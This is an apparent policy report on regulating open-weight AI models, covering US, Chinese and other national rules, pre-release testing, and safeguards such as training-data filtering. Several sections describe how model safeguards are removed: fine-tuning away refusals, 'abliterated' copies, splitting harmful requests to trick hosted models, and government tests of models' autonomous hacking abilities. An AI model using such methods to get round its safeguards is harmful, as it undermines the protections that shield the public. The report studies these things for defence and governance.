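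In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced the first export control designed for model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt because officials judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because restricting them would achieve little when a better model was freely available.

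Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The withdrawal changed almost nothing for developers of open weights, but it mattered more for companies that wanted to store closed weights abroad.

The US government can narrow the exclusion for published technology. In 2020 it did so for files that can be fed straight into a 3D printer to make the main part of a gun, even if they are already online. It could try something similar with dangerous model weights, but it would face First Amendment objections.

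An American developer that sends weights to a foreign testing company before publishing them cannot rely on the exclusion, because the weights are still private technology. The export directive that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 showed how quickly the government could act against unpublished models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The two-page text calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent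 board committee receives the results. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Mascellino's account mentions neither an exemption nor a special duty for open weights. Five of the six signatories have published weights: Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which Mitchell calls a top American developer of open-weight models. On an ordinary reading, their open frontier models are covered as much as their hosted ones.

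But the accord is hard to apply after a model's weights are published. The controls are supposed to work "during training and deployment", and companies should ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. For downloaded copies, a developer can check this only before release, so a sensible auditor would want to see the tests, the board's decision to publish and the plan for handling reports from outside.

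The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that ignored it would suffer some embarrassment, but could face legal trouble only if it had made a false statement about its compliance or broken another law. The accord does not apply to Chinese developers.

### China regulates the public service

China's main rules on chatbots and similar systems are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether through its own app or an API. They do not cover developing a model without offering it to that public.

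Özcan and colleagues describe the Measures as applying to open and closed models alike. This is true of services, since the provider of a chatbot built on downloaded weights has the same duties as the provider of one built on a proprietary model. Uploading weights to a foreign repository probably doesn't count as providing a service to the Chinese public. But DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all run chatbots in China, so at least one version of each company's models has to comply with the Measures.

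The provider must use lawful training data, protect personal information and act on complaints. Its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider also needs a security assessment and must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Özcan and colleagues point out that the rules focus more on content and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities.

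A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets numerical thresholds for the content rules. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it should answer. The second set also covers political and cultural subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard developed from this document took effect in November 2025.

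China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible or audible label on many kinds of AI-generated material, such as realistic synthetic voices and faces, and must add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Online platforms check for these labels when users post material. The software around a model adds most of the labels, so a Chinese company that downloads an open-weight image model has to build the labelling into its own service.

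### Xi's speech and the freedom to publish

No published Chinese rule in force sets a compute threshold above which companies may not release weights. Xi Jinping seemed to confirm that freedom at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks many people read too much into this line. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), he notes that the first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi also ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before today's language models existed, so it is weak evidence of a new decision about their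 weights.

The Interim Measures also pair development with security, giving the two equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. He points out that it could use legal or other means to stop companies from publishing weights. Because it allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

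Webster also explains why political control at home has not led to a ban. Chinese users pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance before they can reach a large audience online. The best models need very expensive hardware to run at full capacity, and that hardware would be hard to hide. Officials can therefore tolerate downloadable weights without worrying much that dissidents will use them to organise. He considers a cyberattack on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a future clampdown.

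This account fits the events better than the idea that Xi had settled on openness. Officials discussed limits with AI companies in the same month as the speech, and the export controls they proposed in October would restrict some foreign deployments. But Webster has to infer official thinking largely from the government's inaction, which could also be because ministries disagree or have not caught up. A Chinese developer should treat open release as current policy, not as a right it can enforce in court.

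### Chinese content rules in weights used abroad

A company can meet some content rules with a filter around its chatbot, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filter. It can also train the model to refuse certain questions or give the official answer, and the downloaded weights include the effects of that training. Webster writes that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release".

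In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models in the comparison. The center ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so a filter on DeepSeek's service cannot explain the result.

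The Action Plan had asked the Center to look for this kind of bias, and a bigger gap would have suited its government, so the Center was hardly neutral. The test also cannot distinguish bias that was trained in deliberately from bias learned from the censored Chinese internet. But the cause matters less to a foreign hospital or newspaper than the answers its copy of the model gives.

The effect may extend beyond politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had run DeepSeek-R1's public weights and asked the model to write code. About 19% of the answers contained serious security flaws when the request had no politically sensitive details. The figure rose to about 27% when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that training to meet China's content rules might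 have created unwanted associations between certain words and poor behaviour. It did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write bad code.

That explanation is only a hypothesis, and results for one model from early 2025 may not apply to Kimi K3. Foreign users can still use the experiment's method to check a model, by running the same ordinary task with and without politically sensitive names and comparing the quality of the work. A list of questions about Chinese history would miss this fault.

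### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

The British government tests open-weight models but does not regulate them specifically. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no British framework aimed at these models. They expected an AI bill that year, but none appeared. Companies must still follow general laws, such as those on data protection and online safety. The UK AI Security Institute can download an open model without the developer's cooperation. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

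In February 2025, the British government also introduced a bill to criminalise making, possessing or supplying image generators designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Because the proposed offence depends on a model's purpose, it would cover a small fine-tuned model that falls below any compute threshold, but not the general model it was made from.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. For models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further criteria, companies must assess and reduce risks over the model's life and set up a system for dealing with incidents. Large foreign companies need a representative in Korea. The law has no general exemption for open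 weights.

The maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The delay gives companies time to ask how duties that last for a model's life apply to weights they no longer control. For now, a large foreign developer would lose little by ignoring the law.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no compute threshold, no fines and no separate rules for open-weight models. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give guidance. A developer's stricter obligations come from older laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, though Japan's copyright law is unusually permissive towards AI training.

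India puts its most specific duties on online platforms. In November 2025 the government published AI governance guidelines that favoured existing laws over a new AI act. Since 20 February 2026, amended internet rules have required services that help people make synthetic audio or video to label it and attach lasting metadata where technically feasible. Platforms must also take down unlawful material within three hours of an official or court order. The main target is a business such as an Indian firm that turns open weights into a video app, and probably not a company that only publishes the weights.

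### The duties compared

| Place | What triggers a duty | Who must act | Are open weights exempt? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The company that trained the model | No | Safety framework, report at release, incident reports; outside audits in Illinois |
| United States, federal | No binding trigger specific to open release | Companies that join the voluntary review or signed the accord | Yes from the review, for now; published weights are generally outside export controls | Pre-release review for covered models; internal and outside checks under the accord |
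| China | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | The service provider | No | Content control, labels, and sometimes a security assessment and algorithm filing |
| United Kingdom | No trigger specific to AI models in general | Depends on the general law | No separate regime | Data protection, online safety and other general duties |
| South Korea | Offering AI products; extra duties from 10²⁶ operations plus other criteria | Developers and companies that offer AI services | No general exemption | Notices, labels, risk management and, for some foreign firms, a representative |
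| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Businesses | No separate regime | Cooperation with the government, without fines |
| India | Running a platform that creates or spreads synthetic media | The platform | Not addressed | Labels, metadata and fast removal |

A compute threshold puts the duty on the developer, who can prepare before publishing, while a service rule puts it on whoever runs the model for the public, who can still change or stop that service. A service rule suits downloaded models better when the problem is a missing label or an unlawful answer, but it doesn't cover a dangerous model that someone runs privately. Only a duty before publication can help with that risk, and the American and Korean thresholds are so high that many capable open-weight models will fall below them.

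### A conflict between Chinese and American rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model to pass China's content tests and publishes the same weights worldwide. The model declines to answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and states Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact. An American contractor then wants to build the model into a research assistant for a federal agency.

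An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are politically neutral and truthful, with priority for historical accuracy and objectivity. The answer about Taiwan would probably fail these requirements, even without any separate restriction on Chinese suppliers. The refusal about Tiananmen is a closer case because a refusal is not a false statement, but an agency could reasonably reject a research tool that will not discuss a major historical event.

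The contractor can fine-tune the model, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 topics that the model avoided, trained it on about 40,000 prompts and published the result as R1 1776. The company reported that R1 1776 answered the sensitive questions and kept its ability to reason. A version like that has a better chance of passing the American test, but a company that offered it as a public chatbot in China would break the Interim Measures.

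A single set of weights can satisfy both governments on these questions only if the model changes its answers by country, and a user with a downloaded copy could easily change the country setting. Separate versions can satisfy both. Only the developer of a hosted model, or a customer it allows to retrain the model, could make the second version. With open weights, the American contractor can make it without asking anyone in China, but then has to show that the new version is accurate and still safe.

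## Testing a model before its weights are released

Under the EU's code of practice and the American state laws, large developers have to assess a model's dangers before they release it, but they choose most of the tests themselves. A developer that publishes weights cannot fix other people's copies, and some people will modify theirs, so it needs to test what the model could do after such changes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

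### Why counting refusals is not enough

Developers of open models have often estimated possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, shows that this method can miss abilities that appear once the model is retrained. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the finished model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to get better at biology, it scored higher than the approximately 20% they estimated for human experts.

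The refusal count still shows what a casual user will encounter, and sometimes it is low enough to decide the assessment on its own. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

No developer can test every possible alteration, so it makes sense to start with the easy ones. Almost anyone can rephrase a request, retry it or download a version of the model with its refusals removed. Connecting the model to a web browser or other tools takes some skill, and training it further in a specialist field takes data, expertise and money. The easy alterations matter most for fraud, because thousands of people might use them. But one capable group would be enough to make a biological weapon,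 so the developer has to consider the harder alterations too.

### Marginal risk in six steps

A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model gives instructions that are already widely available in libraries, the marginal risk of publishing its weights is small. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to analyse marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises as six steps. The steps below use the invented example of a model that writes much better Finnish than earlier open models.

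| Step | What the developer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model, and how | Criminals abroad send Finnish pensioners fake messages from their bank |
| Existing risk | How much of the harm happens without the model | Criminals already send such messages, but clumsy Finnish gives many away |
| Existing defences | What already prevents the harm | Spam filters, and bank checks on unusual payments |
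| Added risk | How much more harm the weights make possible | In a trial, more volunteers believe messages written with the model than messages written with existing tools |
| Ease of defence | How hard it would be to prevent the extra harm | Banks can delay large payments to new accounts, but bad grammar is no longer a warning sign |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong | Volunteers who know they are in a trial may be more suspicious than pensioners |

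Working through the steps keeps developers from blaming their model for all fraud and critics from assuming that banks will do nothing. It also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. They also found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

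More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations did not compare models systematically with existing tools. They also argue that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model or find new ways around its safeguards. They give DeepSeek-R1 as an example, since better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model is still easy to trick. They propose that developers decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. Even after release, a new evaluation can warn defenders and inform the decision on the next model.

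Another problem is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a score of 60 on some test means a model is dangerous, the best open model scores 40, and developers may publish any model within five points of the best existing one. After four releases, the best open model could score 60 without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this drift and advise developers to consider absolute risk, the total danger a model poses, as well as marginal risk. A regulator could also fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the tools available on a set date.

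### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

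For comparison, they tested three open-weight models on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, using a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

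| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not tested |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
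| Compared with people | Below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human baseline, but the model failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, helped run the outside tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly expand what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

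The hacking result mostly reflected the model's general competence. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so the researchers gained nothing by removing its refusals. It usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Later models are much better at this kind of long task, so the result is weak evidence about an open model released today.

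The researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open models and probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several points.

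The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance because two models with equal scores can carry different risks. The researchers used o3 to represent what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. OpenAI can detect some of those attempts and close the account, but it cannot do that to someone with a copy of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concede that they based marginal risk only on test scores, and that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, could matter.

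OpenAI designed the tests, ran most of them and decided to publish, with advice from outside groups. Few universities or small companies could afford to repeat the whole study. They could still remove the refusals from their own model and rerun the tests, which costs far less and would expose the most misleading scores. A government institute could do the more expensive training for the few models that come close to a dangerous level.

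### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking abilities. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

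One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and gave a model credit for each stage it reached on the way from a known flaw to full control of the target. The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
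| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 in the second row comes from The Decoder's account of the results. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

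On average, K3 performed well below the leading closed models and better than the best earlier open one, but it still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

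An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, and a real company would often notice repeated attacks. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its network was deliberately built with a route through it. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company, but the difference is smaller for a small firm with nobody monitoring its network.

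The institutes call their findings preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the browser test alone. They tested the model as shipped and report no results for a fine-tuned version, so their findings give a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve with the weights.

Moonshot set a useful precedent by offering the hosted version first, which gave outsiders eleven days to find problems while the company could still keep the weights private. Governments could ask every developer of a highly capable open model for such an interval, preferably longer and with access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement. However, neither institute had the power to stop the release, and the tests cover only hacking.

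### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well on a test as a given open model, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. A year earlier it had been six to ten. *Open-weight models*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI of its own work, gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

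Estimates of how far open models lag are often lower for overall ability than for hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the gap over time using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts the best recent open models about two to three and a half months behind. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a longer gap overall than in hacking.

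| Source | Model or group of models | What the tests measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
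| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | 2.2 months |

The first five rows all concern the same model, so the choice of test alone can double the gap. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short, single-skill tasks and worse at planning and carrying out a long attack. AISI trusts the result from the long attacks less because it has fewer of them. The number of steps completed also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't solve a particular step or because it lost track of a long job.

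A model's scores can also depend on whether its developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data. A regulator who relies on public scores may therefore think open models are closer to the frontier than they are, and should give more weight to private tests.

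The gap also depends on the date, because it grows daily until a developer releases a better open model, and then it shrinks suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would match the newer ones. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October may partly reflect the same jump.

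The estimates disagree less than they seem to. A reasonable range for the gap is two to four months for general ability on well-known tests, and four to seven months for hacking. None of the estimates can be used for the gap in biology, which needs its own tests.

The lag between closed and open models mainly gives regulators time to prepare. If a closed model with a dangerous new hacking ability comes out in January, an open model with similar ability might follow between May and August, without a host to monitor its users. A cybersecurity agency should start work when the closed model appears and plan for an open one by May. Few legislatures can pass a law in four months, so the powers to respond need to be in place already.

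Software makers may have even less time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release attacked. Open-source developers often publish a fix before they ship it, and they may need to shorten that interval.

Comparing open and closed models on ability alone also leaves out price. An open release can add risk without adding any new ability if it makes attacks cheaper. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

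A developer cannot prove that its open model is safe by showing that it trails the closed frontier. Once closed models can do serious damage, an open model six months behind them will be able to do the same damage six months later, while still trailing the frontier. Tse and colleagues suggest basing the amount of testing on a model's position relative to the closed frontier, with outside audits for any open model that passes it. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce testers, as long as an absolute limit also applies.

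### Meta's change of course on Muse Spark

Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private when it launched the model in 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains how Meta tested the model for use in its own assistant, Meta AI. Before Meta added safeguards, its staff could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and they classed it as "high risk", the middle of the three levels in the company's safety framework.

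Meta then added safeguards and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model. Meta did not test what malicious fine-tuning could do, because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. The report therefore justified only a hosted release.

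Meta tested Muse Spark against three unnamed open models on practical obstacles to carrying out chemical and biological attacks. Muse Spark scored 67% on the chemical tasks, against 53% for the best open model. On the biological tasks, that open model scored 56% against Muse Spark's 50%, and both scored 92% on carrying out an attack. Someone who looked only at marginal risk could have argued that publishing Muse Spark would change little, though the other two open models scored far lower. Meta's framework uses an absolute threshold, so one comparable open model did not lower Muse Spark's rating.

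Meta (2026) reported in July that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, had also reached the high-risk level before safeguards were applied. In August the company said it would publish the weights of version 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the announcement as part of Mark Zuckerberg's campaign for American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same model as version 1.2.

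Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received additional safety training because of the open release and met the thresholds in Meta's framework. It does not say how dangerous the model was before that training, or whether anyone had tried to remove the training and test the model again. If version 1.2 was high risk like its predecessors, the case for publishing it depends on its safeguards surviving fine-tuning, which few safeguards have done so far.

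In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to update a model's safety report promptly when the model moves from closed deployment to open release. On release day, Meta published detailed results in the model card and said the full evaluation report would follow soon. An outside expert who finds a mistake in a report published after the weights can no longer influence the decision to release them, so the full report should come out first.

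Muse Spark Open also needs less hardware than most models of its size. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers. By the rough formula for training compute, the main training run would have needed about 40 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 400 trillion to reach California's. A model can therefore raise serious questions about biological weapons and still fall well below California's threshold.

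### What people have done with open models

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding thousands of AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum, and said that offenders mainly used open models on their own computers. In a milder case, Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after people misused it, but gave few details.

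For language models, the means of misuse are easier to document than the harm. Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models, according to the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Some people want them for fiction, security work or research into the models, and readers cannot tell from download counts how the copies were used. But the number of copies shows that people commonly remove safeguards, so a developer cannot treat removal as unlikely in a risk assessment.

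Public records of misuse are also skewed towards hosted models. OpenAI can publish reports on criminals who use its services to write fraudulent messages because it has their accounts and logs. If the same criminals used a downloaded model, the victim would see only the message, and the police would have little reason to ask which model wrote it. The best-known AI break-in of 2026, at Hugging Face, was also the work of OpenAI's models. Such cases don't show that hosted models are more dangerous, because their misuse is much easier to detect.

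Supporters of open release often point out that the disasters critics predicted have not happened. This is good evidence against harm that would be frequent and visible. For example, if critics had predicted that an open model would double bank fraud within a year, and banks' fraud losses had stayed flat, the prediction would have been wrong.

A clean record is much weaker evidence when disasters are rare. If disasters caused by open models happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 3/*T*. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, almost four years ago. Even a perfect record since then would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 0.8 disasters a year.

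The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, although models have become much more capable since 2023. Four years without a disaster from weaker models are weak evidence about the safety of one that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. For models at least as capable as GLM-5.2, the record is less than six months long, and the same formula would allow about six disasters a year. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, but it is high enough that a regulator cannot wait for more incident data before judging whether these models are safe.

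## Building safeguards that survive download

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can keep the weights private or try to build in a safeguard that still works after people modify the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply. Researchers have mainly tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data and training the model to resist later changes. Filtering the data has held up much better in tests, but a capable attacker who has the right data can still undo it for very little money.

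### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Later safety training tends to hide dangerous knowledge without erasing it. With data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts. An attacker then has to train the model on that subject, which takes more work than recovering hidden knowledge.

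Deciding what to remove from hundreds of millions of training documents in many languages is difficult. Filters miss dangerous material if they are too narrow and remove useful science if they are too broad. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A regulator who first hears of a model when it is ready for release is therefore too late to ask for filtering.

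### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model got all the data and the others got filtered versions, with some text repeated so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms that an AI model had extracted from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents passed this stage. A small classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% in the higher-quality set for the final phase. A milder version used the classifier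 in the final phase and removed about 5% of that set. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Many of these were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

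Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after pretraining.

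The filtered models also still lacked the dangerous biology knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous subject. Filtering therefore offers good protection against accidental removal of the safeguard. For example, a firm that adapts a filtered model to its customer emails is unlikely to restore any knowledge of pathogens.

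Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information during use. They wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Someone could do the same by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

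O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the paper could read it without help. But a model can also explain the paper to someone who would not otherwise understand it. On the other hand, human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, so it is unclear how much filtering would slow an attacker who has a search engine.

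The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The study was also limited to small, text-only models without chatbot training, and a more skilled attacker might have broken the safeguard sooner.

### Better filters, and a cheap reversal

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about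 one-thirtieth.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the knowledge, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Their filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which eases the worry that a model without that knowledge would not recognise which questions to refuse.

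*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used some of the removed text during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, a suppression step made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Bringing a model with a billion parameters up to an unfiltered model's level then took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General ability barely changed, but the model got somewhat worse at biology. The advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

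The twentyfold improvement means an attacker would need about twenty novels' worth of medical text, since 0.10 million tokens is about the length of one novel. That is still a tiny amount of training. However, the suppressed model remained worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after much longer fine-tuning.

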